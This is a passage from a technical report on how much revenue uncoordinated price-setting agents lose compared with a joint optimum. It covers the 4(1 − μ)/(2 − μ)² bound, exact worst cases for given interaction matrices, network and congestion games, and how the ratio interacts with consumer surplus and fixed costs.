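Q(t) ≥ (1 − μ) × (sum of dᵢtᵢ²).

The agents no longer interact on the right-hand side. The planner's gain is at most the sum of n separate parabolas, eᵢtᵢ − (1 − μ)dᵢtᵢ², and the peak of each is eᵢ² ÷ (4(1 − μ)dᵢ). Hence

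gain ≤ (sum of eᵢ²/dᵢ) ÷ (4(1 − μ)).

For the externalities, the tool is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the square of a weighted sum is at most the total weight times the weighted sum of the squares. Applied to eᵢ, with the absolute cross-effects as weights, it gives

eᵢ² ≤ (sum of |bⱼᵢ|) × (sum of |bⱼᵢ|pⱼ²), both over j ≠ i.

The first factor is the absolute column sum of agent i, which is at most μdᵢ. Divide by dᵢ and add up over all agents i. In the total, each pⱼ² appears once for every agent that affects agent j, with combined weight equal to the absolute row sum of agent j, which is at most μdⱼ. So

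sum of eᵢ²/dᵢ ≤ μ² × (sum of dⱼpⱼ²) = μ²W(p).

The right-hand side is μ² times equilibrium revenue, because of the formula for revenue at the start of the proof. Combining the two bounds,

W(joint optimum) − W(p) ≤ μ² ÷ (4(1 − μ)) × W(p).

The efficiency ratio is therefore at least 1 ÷ (1 + μ²/(4(1 − μ))), which simplifies to 4(1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ)².

### Why the proof needs both rows and columns

The column sums limit how much each agent can harm or help the others, and the row sums limit how much the others combined can harm or help that agent. The curvature step uses the average of the two.

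The guarantee fails without the column condition. Suppose there are nine agents, each with an intercept of 10 and an own-effect of −1. One agent is the leader, and each unit increase in its price raises demand for each of the other eight, the followers, by 0.5. There are no other cross-effects, so every row ratio is 0 or 0.5. If the row condition were sufficient, the equilibrium would earn at least 8/9 of the optimal revenue. But the leader's column ratio is 4. At equilibrium the leader charges 5, the followers charge 6.25, and total revenue is 337.5. The planner would raise the leader's price to 30 and the followers' prices to 12.5, for a total of 650, so the efficiency ratio is only 0.52. With sixteen followers instead of eight, the planner's revenue has no upper limit.

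Part of that loss arises because the linear model allows impossible negative demand: at a price of 30, the leader's demand is −20. If the planner can't set the price above 10, where the leader's sales reach zero, the best total is 450 and the ratio is 0.75, which is still well below 8/9. The remaining gap is commercially realistic because the planner sacrifices one product to help eight others, which the agent in charge of that product would never do.

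Columns alone are not enough either. Reverse the influence, so that one agent's demand rises by 0.5 with the price of each of eight others. Now every column ratio is 0 or 0.5 and one row ratio is 4. Each of the eight agents ignores only a modest effect, but all eight effects fall on the same product, and the ratio is 0.65. (If no product's sales can go below zero, it is 0.68.)

### The size of the guarantee

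The table lists the bound for several values of μ, along with the most a planner could add to equilibrium revenue, μ² ÷ (4(1 − μ)).

| μ | Guaranteed efficiency ratio | Largest possible gain from coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.980 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.640 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.331 | 203% |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | 2,450% |

The largest loss, as a share of the optimum, is μ² ÷ (2 − μ)², or about μ²/4 when μ is small. If cross-effects are a tenth of own-effects, for example, the loss is at most 0.3%. At low μ, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of μ because weak cross-effects mean both that the planner wants to change prices only a little and that each unit of change is worth little.

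Solving the same formula for μ gives the largest value that a given tolerance for loss allows. To keep the loss below 1%, μ must be at most 0.18. The limit rises to 0.37 for a tolerance of 5% and to 0.48 for 10%. The guarantee drops below half of the optimum at a μ of about 0.83.

Beyond that, the guarantee falls quickly. Near μ = 1 the bound is roughly 4(1 − μ), so each increase of 0.01 in μ lowers the guarantee by about four percentage points. We can conclude almost nothing about efficiency from an estimate of 0.9 if the true value might be 0.99, while the difference between 0.1 and 0.19 hardly matters.

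### Identical agents reach the bound

A lower bound may be far below anything that actually happens. This one is not, as Chen and colleagues show with N identical agents. Each has intercept a and own-effect −1, and every cross-effect equals the same positive number ρ. Every row and column ratio is then (N − 1)ρ, so

μ = (N − 1)ρ.

By symmetry all agents charge the same price, and so does the planner:

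equilibrium price = a ÷ (2 − μ), planner's price = a ÷ (2(1 − μ)).

Total revenue is Na² ÷ (2 − μ)² at equilibrium and Na² ÷ (4(1 − μ)) at the optimum. The ratio of the first to the second is 4(1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ)², which exactly matches the guarantee. This holds for every μ from 0 up to 1, even with only two agents, so no better bound that uses only μ is possible.

The proof shows why identical substitutes do so badly. The inequality for |tᵢtⱼ| holds with equality when all price changes are equal, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does when all prices are equal. Every row and column also reaches the limit μ. Because the cross-effects are positive, the gains diminish as slowly as possible when all prices rise together.

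For complements the bound is usually too pessimistic. Changing the cross-effect in the first two-agent example to −0.5 leaves μ at 0.5. Both agents now charge 4 where the planner would charge 3.33, and the efficiency ratio is 0.96. A ratio of 8/9 is still possible, but it requires intercepts of 10 and −10, which give the second agent a quantity of −6.67 and a price of −6.67. No such market could exist, but the theorem covers it because it allows any intercepts. If neither equilibrium price is negative, the ratio for these two complements cannot fall below 12/13, or 0.923.

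Differences between agents can reduce the loss too. Sun (2006), in *Price of anarchy in a Bertrand oligopoly market*, found that the worst case occurs when demand is uniform and the sellers don't differ in quality, and inferred that many real markets may perform close to the optimum. However, moderate differences in quality or popularity leave the agents close to the worst case. With six agents and ρ = 0.1, μ is 0.5 and the ratio for identical agents is 0.889. Halving the intercepts of three agents raises the ratio only to 0.894. Giving one agent all the baseline demand, so that the other intercepts are zero, raises it to 0.964.

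### More agents, more coupling

The formula μ = (N − 1)ρ has an awkward consequence. If each pair of agents affects each other by a fixed amount, however small, adding agents eventually breaks the condition. With an intercept of 10 and ρ = 0.1:

| Agents | μ | Equilibrium price | Planner's price | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.56 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 10 | 0.889 |
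| 8 | 0.7 | 7.69 | 16.67 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.09 | 50 | 0.331 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | No finite optimum | None |

The relationship between any two agents is the same in every row. Testing any pair would show a cross-effect one-tenth the size of the own-effect and, in a market of two, a loss of 0.3%. With eleven agents, a common price rise no longer reduces anyone's sales, because each agent loses one unit for every unit added to its own price and gains back a tenth of a unit from each of its ten rivals. The planner could raise prices without limit, while the agents still have a unique equilibrium at a price of 10.

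Whether ρ stays fixed depends on what the agents are doing. To hold μ at 0.5 with 101 identical agents, each pairwise effect would have to be 0.005. This is plausible for sellers of substitutes. When a seller loses sales by raising its price, its column ratio is the share of those sales that the other sellers pick up. Farahat and Perakis (2011), in *A comparison of bertrand and cournot profits in oligopolies with differentiated products*, call the largest such ratio the "competition intensity". If every customer who leaves buys at most one unit elsewhere, the ratio cannot exceed 1 however many sellers there are, because the rivals share the same departing customers. If half of those customers leave the market, the ratio is 0.5 whether there are three identical sellers or three hundred. New sellers raise μ only if they keep more of these customers in the market.

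No such accounting protects agents that draw on a common pool, where μ is N − 1 and dominance already fails with two agents.

The 2011 paper also allows a limited extension to agents that choose quantities instead of prices. It compares price and quantity competition among firms that sell substitutes and share the same sensitivities to their own and rivals' prices, but differ in cost and quality. Total profit is at least as high under quantity competition if there are fewer than 28 firms or the competition intensity is below 0.909. A planner can reach the same optimum through prices or quantities, so in these cases the lower bound for price-setting agents also holds for quantity-setting ones, at least when every firm sells something.

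### Where the bound came from

The bound predates the 2026 paper. In an MIT thesis supervised by Georgia Perakis, Sun compared sellers' total profits under price competition with their total profits under coordination. Sun derived lower and upper bounds on the ratio from the price sensitivity matrix alone for symmetric linear demand, and a lower bound for asymmetric linear demand. A conference paper, *Loss of Efficiency due to Price Competition in Markets with Differentiated Products* (2007), presented similar bounds for substitutes and again found that the worst case occurs when sellers are identical. In 2009, Farahat and Perakis published sharp bounds that covered firms with several products each. By then, the formula 4(1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ)² was available for symmetric substitutes.

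In the January 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues assumed a symmetric interaction matrix, though they allowed complements, and presented the bound as their main contribution. In the revision, they credit the earlier work for the case of symmetric substitutes and claim instead that the bound holds even when cross-effects are asymmetric and of either sign. Anyone applying the theorem to agents with unequal influence needs the revised version.

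The extension required a new proof. The January proof relies on a symmetric matrix, for which any set of prices splits into independent patterns, such as "all prices up together" or "one up, the other down". Within each pattern, the group behaves like a single product whose revenue is a parabola that peaks at the planner's price. If the equilibrium price is s times the planner's, the agents earn s(2 − s) times the maximum revenue in that pattern. The proof shows that s always lies between 2(1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ) and 2(1 + μ) ÷ (2 + μ). For μ = 0.5, these limits are 2/3 and 1.2, which give revenue ratios of 0.889 and 0.96, the values for the two identical substitutes and the two identical complements.

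Without symmetry, the patterns that simplify the agents' equilibrium conditions differ from those that simplify the planner's problem, and the prices do not split in this way. The revised proof instead calculates the loss at equilibrium from the externalities that the agents ignore there. This calculation is exact up to the step that introduces μ, so it also gives the exact worst-case ratio for any given interaction matrix.

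## How the pattern of influence changes the loss

Two markets with the same μ may lose very different shares of their revenue, because the loss also depends on which agents affect which others and whether each effect is positive or negative. Chen and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for these factors and gives the lowest efficiency ratio that any choice of intercepts can produce for a given interaction matrix.

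### The exact worst case for a given matrix

As before, dᵢ is the size of agent i's own-effect. The calculation has three steps.

1. Divide each cross-effect by the geometric mean of the two agents' own-effects, mᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ ÷ √(dᵢdⱼ), and put zeros on the diagonal. Call this matrix M. If every own-effect is −1, M is simply the interaction matrix without its diagonal.
2. Average M with its transpose to get S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and compute Q = M(I − S)⁻¹Mᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. (This Q is a matrix, unlike the function Q(t) in the proof.)
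3. Find the largest eigenvalue of Q, and call it q. The worst-case efficiency ratio is 4 ÷ (4 + q).

The formula comes from the exact expression for the planner's gain, ¼eᵀH⁻¹e, after a change of units. Let zᵢ = √dᵢ × pᵢ, where p is the vector of equilibrium prices. Equilibrium revenue is the sum of the zᵢ², and the planner's gain is ¼zᵀQz. In Q, the factor Mᵀ turns prices into externalities, and (I − S)⁻¹ reflects how far the planner can move prices before the gain stops growing. The gain is at most q/4 times equilibrium revenue, and it reaches this bound when z is an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue q. Some set of intercepts always produces such prices, because we can solve each agent's equilibrium condition for its intercept.

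In the first two-agent example, M has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q has rows (1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/3). The eigenvalues of Q are 1/2 and 1/6, so the worst case is 4 ÷ 4.5 = 8/9, as before.

Chen and colleagues state the formula for μ < 1, but the derivation only requires H to be positive definite, meaning that any change in prices away from the planner's optimum reduces total revenue. Some matrices with μ above 1 are also positive definite.

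### A star and a ring

Suppose one central product competes with four niche products that do not compete with one another. All own-effects are −1, and the cross-effect between the central product and each niche product is 0.15 in both directions. The central product has a row ratio of 0.6 and each niche product has 0.15, so μ is 0.6 and the general bound is 0.816.

For a symmetric M, each eigenvalue λ of M gives an eigenvalue λ²/(1 − λ) of Q. The star's M has eigenvalues 0.3, −0.3 and 0, so q = 0.09 ÷ 0.7 = 0.129. The exact worst case is therefore 0.969, a loss of 3%, whereas the bound from μ alone allows a loss of 18%.

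This worst case arises with ordinary numbers. If the centre has an intercept of 20 and the others have intercepts of 10, the equilibrium prices are 11.76 and 5.88, and total revenue is 276.8. The planner would charge 14.29 and 7.14 and earn 285.7.

In a ring of five agents, each affects only its two neighbours, with a cross-effect of 0.3. Every row ratio is 0.6, so μ is the same as in the star, but the exact worst case is 0.816. Chen and colleagues prove that substitutes with equal own-effects reach the general bound whenever every row ratio equals μ, even if the individual cross-effects differ. Having few links per agent therefore does not by itself reduce the loss. The star does better because only one of its agents is heavily exposed to the others, while the general bound also covers cases where all of them are.

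The general bound can be far below the exact worst case. With a hundred niche products and cross-effects of 0.009, μ is 0.9 and the general bound is 0.331, but the exact worst case is 0.998.

We can also avoid computing Q by using the spectral norm of M, which never exceeds μ. Chen and colleagues prove that the general bound still holds with this norm in place of μ. For symmetric substitutes, such as the star, the resulting bound gives the exact worst case.

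### Substitutes, complements and mixtures

The parameter μ ignores signs, but the loss depends on them. For symmetric cross-effects, the worst case is the lowest value of

4(1 − λ) ÷ (2 − λ)²

over all eigenvalues λ of M. An eigenvalue of +0.5 gives 0.889, and one of −0.5 gives 0.96. Both produce externalities of the same size, but a planner who changes prices along the corresponding pattern meets a curvature of 1 − λ, which is 0.5 in one case and 1.5 in the other. With the lower curvature, the planner can move three times as far before the gains run out.

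Suppose six identical agents have cross-effects that are all 0.1 in size. If they sell substitutes, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.1, and the worst-case ratio is 0.889. If they sell complements, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.1, and the worst-case ratio over all intercepts is 0.96. With only two complements, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and unusual intercepts can still lower the ratio to 0.889. A star also has matching positive and negative eigenvalues, so its worst-case ratio is the same for substitutes and complements, although different intercepts produce it.

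Cross-effects between two agents can also have opposite signs. Here are the three possibilities for two agents with intercepts of 10, own-effects of −1 and cross-effects of size 0.5:

| Effect on agent 1's demand | Effect on agent 2's demand | Equilibrium prices | Planner's prices | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 10 and 10 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.88 and 3.53 | 5 and 5 | 0.941 |
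| −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 and 4 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 0.960 |

In the middle row, the two cross-effects cancel in total revenue, so the planner prices each product as if the other did not exist. The agents still react to each other, which reduces total revenue by 5.9% from the optimum. Both eigenvalues of Q are 0.25, so the loss is the same for all intercepts.

### One agent that influences everyone

In the patterns so far, the loss is no larger than one would expect from μ. With one-way influence, it can be larger than one would expect from the row ratios, as in the earlier example of a leader with eight followers. That example had fixed intercepts, and other intercepts can make the loss larger still. Suppose one agent affects nine followers with strength 0.5, there are no other cross-effects, and all own-effects are −1. One would expect a worst case of 0.889 from the row ratios, but the exact worst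 case is 0.44.

To derive this, let N be the number of agents and ρ the strength of the influence. Only the influencer creates an externality, which is e₁ = ρ × (sum of the followers' prices). If the planner changes the influencer's price by t₁ and each follower's price by tⱼ, total revenue changes by

e₁t₁ − t₁² − (sum of tⱼ²) + ρt₁ × (sum of tⱼ).

For any t₁, the best change in each follower's price is ρt₁/2. Substituting this gives

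e₁t₁ − (1 − k)t₁², where k = (N − 1)ρ²/4.

The peak of this parabola is e₁² ÷ (4(1 − k)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e₁² is at most (N − 1)ρ² times the sum of the followers' squared prices, which is at most 4k times equilibrium revenue. The planner's gain is therefore at most k/(1 − k) times equilibrium revenue, and the efficiency ratio is at least

1 − k = 1 − (N − 1)ρ²/4.

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.5625, or 0.4375. Both inequalities hold with equality if the followers all charge the same price and the influencer charges zero. This happens, for example, when the influencer has an intercept of 0 and each follower has an intercept of 10. At equilibrium, the influencer charges 0, each follower charges 5, and total revenue is 225. The planner would charge 25.71 for the influencer's product and 11.43 for each of the others, for a total revenue of 514.3, so the ratio of equilibrium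 revenue to the planner's is 0.4375.

This optimum isn't realistic, because the influencer would have to sell −25.7 units. If we rule out negative sales and negative intercepts, the worst ratio is 0.64. It occurs, for example, when the influencer's intercept is 36 and each follower's is 7. The equilibrium prices are then 18 and 8, and total revenue is 900. The planner would raise the influencer's price to 36, where it sells nothing, and charge 12.5 for each of the other products, which brings total revenue to 1,406. Even with these restrictions, the loss is more than three times what we would expect from the row ratios.

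The influencer's column ratio is 4.5, so this market does not satisfy two-sided dominance. The spectral norm of M is 1.5, which is also a warning sign. If the nine agents influence the one instead, the exact worst case is still 0.4375.

Research on opinion formation reached a similar conclusion about one-way influence. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) studies a game in which each agent has a fixed private opinion and chooses a public one. An agent's cost is the squared distance between the two, plus the weighted squared distances between its public opinion and those of the agents it listens to. The joint objective is to minimise total cost. If the two agents in every pair give each other equal weight, the efficiency ratio is at least 8/9 (at most 9/8 in the paper's notation), however strong the links are.

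One-way listening removes this guarantee. Suppose ten followers have private opinion 0 and listen to a leader with private opinion 1, who listens to nobody. Each follower compromises at 0.5 and has a cost of 0.5, for a total of 5. If the leader moved to 0, the followers would have no cost and the leader's would be 1, so the ratio is at most 0.2, and it falls towards zero as the number of followers grows. Bindel and colleagues also find a small remedy. If the leader starts listening to one follower, its public opinion moves to 2/3 and the followers move to 1/3, which cuts each other follower's cost from 0.5 to 0.22.

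The loss can be large even when no agent has many direct listeners. In a tree where each agent has eight direct listeners, the ratio also falls towards zero as the tree grows.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2016), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class*, identify a condition that prevents this. For some number r below 1, the total weight that others give to each agent's opinion must be at most r times the total weight in that agent's own cost, including the weight on its private opinion. The efficiency ratio is then at least 1 − r. In matrix terms, the condition is column dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix. Row dominance holds in these games as long as every agent gives some weight to its private opinion. Chen, Chen and Lu also construct large trees in which the ratio tends to zero even though only a small fraction of agents break the condition.

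These bounds do not apply to prices, because the payoffs have a different form. An agent's opinion cost includes the squares of other agents' opinions, whereas a seller that charges zero earns zero whatever the others do.

### Demand that is not linear

The exact formula assumes linear demand. Chen and colleagues extend the general bound to curved demand if prices lie between zero and a cap, demand is smooth and never negative, and two-sided dominance holds with the same μ at every permitted set of prices. They also require each product's demand to be jointly concave in all the prices, which means it never rises above any of its tangent planes. This is the most restrictive requirement, and concavity in each price separately does not satisfy it.

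We can reuse the linear proof by replacing each demand function with its tangent plane at the equilibrium. True demand is never higher than the tangent, and prices are not negative, so the planner can gain no more in the true market than in the linear one. An agent that charges the maximum price would charge more if it could, which means it sells at least as much as the linear formula dᵢpᵢ gives. The bound therefore holds at every equilibrium, including those at the cap.

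This argument uses the interaction matrix only at the equilibrium, so the coupling there is enough to calculate a bound, and it may be lower than μ. For example, add a curved term to the first two-agent example and cap both prices at 7:

D₁ = 10 − p₁ − 0.05p₁² + 0.5p₂,

with the same formula for agent 2 after swapping the prices. At zero prices the coupling is 0.5, which guarantees 0.889. But own-effects grow with price, and at the equilibrium price of 4.57 the coupling is only 0.34, which guarantees 0.957. The planner would charge 5.49, and the actual ratio is 0.966.

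Joint concavity and two-sided dominance ensure that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium is efficient enough, but not that there is only one. For uniqueness, Chen and colleagues add a condition on marginal revenue. There must be a number κ < 1 such that, for every agent and at all permitted prices,

sum of |∂²uᵢ/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ| over j ≠ i ≤ κ|∂²uᵢ/∂pᵢ²|.

This condition is row dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix with a fixed margin. With curved demand it is a separate requirement, because another agent's effect on demand can change with an agent's own price, which adds a term to the left-hand side. If the condition holds, simultaneous best responses also converge, and each round multiplies the largest gap by at most κ. In the example above, κ is 0.25.

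Many plausible demand functions are not jointly concave. (Logit demand, a common model of how customers choose between products, is one of them.) Chen and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker bound, which requires each agent's revenue to be strictly concave in its own price but allows demand to rise somewhat above its tangent. Multiply each product's excess demand above the tangent by its price, and add up the results. This total must be at most

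η × (sum of dᵢtᵢ²),

where tᵢ is the distance of each price from its equilibrium value and dᵢ is the own-effect at equilibrium. If η is below 1 − μ, the efficiency ratio is at least

4(1 − μ − η) ÷ (4(1 − μ − η) + μ²).

In effect, η reduces the curvature that limits the planner's gain. With μ = 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.889 at η = 0 to 0.83 at η = 0.2, 0.62 at η = 0.4 and 0.14 at η = 0.49.

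It may be hard to show that η is small. Chen and colleagues offer a simple test, which multiplies each agent's price cap by an upper bound on the upward curvature of demand relative to the smallest own-effects, adds the results for all agents, and halves the total. With a cap of 10 and own-effects of at least 1, two agents pass with η = 0.2 if the second derivative of demand is at most 0.02 in every direction. For twenty agents, the limit is 0.002. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails it may still be efficient.

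### Quadratic network games

The same mathematics applies to agents that choose how much effort to put into joint work. In a model described by Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, agent i chooses an effort xᵢ of at least zero and receives

uᵢ = βᵢxᵢ − ½γxᵢ² + xᵢ × (sum of gᵢⱼxⱼ over j ≠ i).

The first term is the benefit of working alone, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is the benefit of working with others. The joint objective is total welfare, the sum of all these payoffs. Let r be the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the matrix with entries gᵢⱼ/γ. If the links are symmetric and never negative, and r is below 1/2, the price of anarchy on the scale used here is

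(1 − 2r) ÷ (1 − r)².

A seller's revenue has the same form, with aᵢ in place of βᵢ and twice the own-effect in place of γ, so the spectral radius is half the largest eigenvalue of M. The formula gives 8/9 for the first two-agent pricing example, where r is 0.25, and 0.969 for the star, where r is 0.15. As in pricing, the equilibrium is unique for r below 1, but the planner has a finite optimum only for r below 1/2.

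Golub assumes symmetric links and equal costs, and lists removing these assumptions as an open question. The formula based on Q allows asymmetric links and unequal costs. To apply it to Golub's game, we set dᵢ = γᵢ/2 and bᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ, since the algebra is the same whether the actions are prices or efforts. This gives a valid lower bound, but it may not be exact because the worst case may require some βᵢ to be negative.

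*Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) handles asymmetric links differently, by constructing a single function that approximately tracks every agent's incentives and bounding the welfare loss at that function's maximum. One version of the bound uses the eigenvalues of the sum of the link matrix and its transpose, and a looser version uses row sums plus column sums. With asymmetric links, the maximum is only an approximate equilibrium, so the result bounds the price of anarchy only for symmetric networks. Even there, the bound is conservative. For six identical agents with μ = 0.5, the eigenvalue version guarantees 0.21 and the row-and-column version 0.07, while the true worst case is 0.889.

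The payoffs in the two games share a formula, but the quadratic term represents different things. In the effort game, it is the agent's own cost. In the pricing game, it represents the sales an agent loses when it raises its price. Customers who stop buying or pay more have no payoff in the model, so total revenue in the pricing game covers only the sellers, whereas total welfare in the effort game covers everyone in the model.

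## Efficiency for whom: what the ratio measures

In the first two-agent pricing example, the sellers earn 88.9% as much revenue at equilibrium as they would at the joint optimum. The 11.1% shortfall is a loss to the sellers. Whether anyone else loses depends on how the customers are affected, and so far this report has treated customers only as a source of demand.

### Adding the customers

Economists usually derive linear demand from the preferences of a single representative buyer who stands in for all customers. Choné and Linnemer (2020), in *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, trace this approach to work by Richard Levitan and Martin Shubik in the 1960s. The buyer values a purchase of q₁ and q₂ units at a sum of money that is quadratic in the quantities. For the two-agent example, this value is

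U = 20q₁ + 20q₂ − ⅔(q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂).

The buyer keeps buying each product until one more unit is worth exactly its price. For product 1 this gives

p₁ = 20 − (4/3)q₁ − (2/3)q₂,

and product 2 has the same equation with the quantities swapped. Solving the two equations for the quantities gives the demand functions of the example.

Consumer surplus is the value of the purchases minus what the buyer pays for them. Substituting the prices into U − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ gives ⅔(q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂), or 2q² when both quantities equal q. Since production costs nothing here, total surplus is consumer surplus plus revenue.

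| | Free products | Nash equilibrium | Sellers' joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 0 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Units sold by each agent | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Total revenue | 0 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Consumer surplus | 200 | 88.9 | 50 |
| Total surplus | 200 | 177.8 | 150 |

Total surplus is largest when the products are free, because any price above the production cost of zero stops buyers from taking units they value. Uncoordinated pricing achieves 177.8 of the possible 200, and coordinated pricing achieves 150. Coordination earns the sellers an extra 11.1, but customers lose 38.9, or 3.5 for every unit of extra revenue.

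This conflict arises because the products are substitutes. With complements, coordination lowers prices instead. When the cross-effects are −0.5, coordination raises revenue from 32 to 33.3 and consumer surplus from 10.7 to 16.7, so both sides gain.

### Weak coupling means weak competition

For identical substitutes, we can calculate the total-surplus ratio for any μ. If a common price cuts sales by a fraction s from their level at a price of zero, total surplus is (1 − s²) times its maximum. At the sellers' joint optimum, s is 1/2 for every μ, and at the equilibrium it is (1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ).

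| μ | Revenue ratio at equilibrium | Total-surplus ratio at equilibrium | Total-surplus ratio at sellers' joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.640 | 0.960 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.331 | 0.992 | 0.75 |

The two equilibrium ratios move in opposite directions, and they agree at μ = 0.5 only by coincidence. When μ is close to zero, each seller has almost no competition, so it charges nearly the monopoly price and coordination would add little revenue. When μ is close to 1, competition pushes prices far below the revenue-maximising level, which hurts sellers and benefits nearly everyone else. The efficiency guarantee for substitutes is therefore strongest in markets where customers have the least protection from high prices.

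This calculation requires symmetric cross-effects. Choné and Linnemer explain that linear demand comes from a quadratic utility of this kind only if the matrix of price effects, with its signs reversed, is symmetric and positive definite. Suppose instead that the effect of agent 1's price on agent 2's demand is 0.3, while the reverse effect stays at 0.5. If both prices rise from 0 to 10, the customers' loss, measured as the area under the demand curves, is 130 if price 1 rises first and 150 if price 2 does. The revenue bound of Chen and colleagues still applies to such a market, but consumer surplus no longer has a single value.

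A representative buyer is also a crude model of customers who each buy only a few of the products on offer, but the linear demand functions do not depend on that assumption. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) derives linear demand from varied consumers who each choose one product.

### One firm or two rivals

If one firm owns both products and runs both agents, revenue is a sensible joint objective for deciding whether to build a coordinator, because the firm keeps the extra 11.1. Its customers still lose 38.9, but people don't usually expect a firm to count this loss when it sets its own prices.

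If the agents belong to rival sellers, the joint optimum is the price a cartel would choose, and competition law in most countries forbids the sellers to agree on it. Game theorists often call the outcome with the highest total payoff the "social optimum", even when the players are firms and the total leaves out their customers. Apt and Schäfer (2011) note in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that in Cournot competition this optimum has a higher price than the Nash equilibrium. In such a market, a low efficiency ratio is a sign that competition is working.

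An online marketplace that hosts the two sellers also benefits from higher revenue if it charges a commission. Chen and colleagues point out that their bound then limits the extra fees the marketplace could earn by coordinating prices through pricing tools or recommendations. With a 10% commission, coordination would raise its fees from 8.9 to 10. They describe such tools as a way to "recover" lost revenue, a description that suits a single firm better than a platform whose sellers compete with each other.

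Sharing information can also set sellers' interests against customers', even without an agreement on price. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) studies players who report private information to a mediator and receive recommendations in return, in a class of games that includes linear price competition. Every player does at least as well as it would without communication. In a similar model of price competition, *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) finds that customers do best when the mediator tells the firms nothing they don't already know.

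A regulator would start from a different objective, such as consumer surplus. *Taxes and Market Power* (2021) uses the same kind of quadratic utility to find the taxes and subsidies that maximise it while balancing the budget. These can help customers only if the products are to some degree substitutes or complements. Revenue is the right measure when a single owner wants to know what coordination is worth to it. But higher revenue can leave the public worse off, and with substitutes it usually does.

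### The ratio depends on where zero is

Even a single owner can get very different ratios from the same market. Suppose each agent in the example also has a fixed cost of 40, perhaps for servers. A fixed cost does not affect best responses, so both agents still charge 6.67, and the planner would still choose 10. But total profit is now 8.9 at the equilibrium and 20 at the joint optimum, so the efficiency ratio falls from 0.889 to 0.44.

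With a fixed cost of 44 each, the ratio is 0.07. At 45, the agents lose money at equilibrium, so the ratio is negative. With a grant of 1,000 each instead, the ratio is 0.995. The difference between the equilibrium and the optimum is 11.1 in every case.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers costs per unit but not fixed costs. Its bound holds for revenue, or for profit before fixed costs.

Payoffs can also change in more complicated ways without affecting behaviour. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) calls two games strategically equivalent if each agent's payoffs in the two games differ only by a term that does not depend on its own action. In the pricing example, deducting 3.33p₂ from agent 1's payoff and 3.33p₁ from agent 2's leaves the equilibrium prices unchanged, because neither agent can influence its own deduction. But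 the deductions exactly cancel the externalities at that equilibrium, so it becomes the joint optimum and the ratio is 1. Someone who sees only the agents' prices therefore cannot tell whether the ratio is 0.44, 0.889 or 1.

### An unbounded price of anarchy

Piliouras and colleagues show how much this matters for one of the best-known guarantees in the field. In a congestion game, agents choose among resources such as network links or machines, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many agents use it. If that cost is ax + b for x users, with a and b nonnegative, the efficiency ratio is at least 0.4 (at most 5/2 in the usual notation). If b can be negative, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero, even when the cost is positive for every possible number of users and there are only two agents with two options each.

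To see why, take the earlier example of two agents who toss coins to choose between two identical links, but replace the links with machines. The cost to each agent is the number of agents on its machine, and the efficiency ratio is 2/3. Now subtract 0.99 from the cost of using either machine. Each agent's cost becomes 0.01 alone and 1.01 when sharing, and the coin toss is still an equilibrium. The expected cost is 0.51 against an optimum of 0.01, so the ratio falls to about 0.02. Apart from the units, this is one of the two constructions in their proof.

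The coefficient b can be negative in realistic cases. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that needs one second for its first task and two seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down in between, so x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. Curves fitted to real data can also easily have negative coefficients.

They conclude that the classical bound depends on an algebraic convention that makes no difference to the agents. That is right about behaviour, but the convention does have a practical meaning: if a and b are not negative, doubling the number of users can at most double the cost. In the example above, going from one user to two multiplies it by 101. An engineer who knows that costs rise no faster than use can still rely on the 0.4. Averaging over equilibria according to how often learning agents reach them does not restore a general guarantee, since Piliouras and colleagues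 show that shifting the costs can make this average arbitrarily bad too. (They also argue that learning agents tend to avoid the worst equilibria, a separate objection to worst-case bounds.)

### Absolute loss and stated baselines

The simplest reply is to report the loss itself. In the pricing example, the loss is 11.1 with a fixed cost, a grant or neither, and this is the number to compare with the cost of a coordinator. But the loss depends on the size of the market. Doubling both intercepts quadruples it, so no bound on the loss can depend on μ alone.

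A ratio can also avoid the problem if it measures improvement over a stated baseline:

(W(equilibrium) − W(baseline)) ÷ (W(joint optimum) − W(baseline)).

Adding a constant to the payoffs shifts the baseline, the achieved value and the optimum equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Suppose the firm charged 5 for each product and earned 75 in total before it installed its agents. The agents have raised revenue by 13.9 out of a possible 25, so the ratio is 0.56 with or without fixed costs. The usual revenue ratio is the special case with a baseline of zero.

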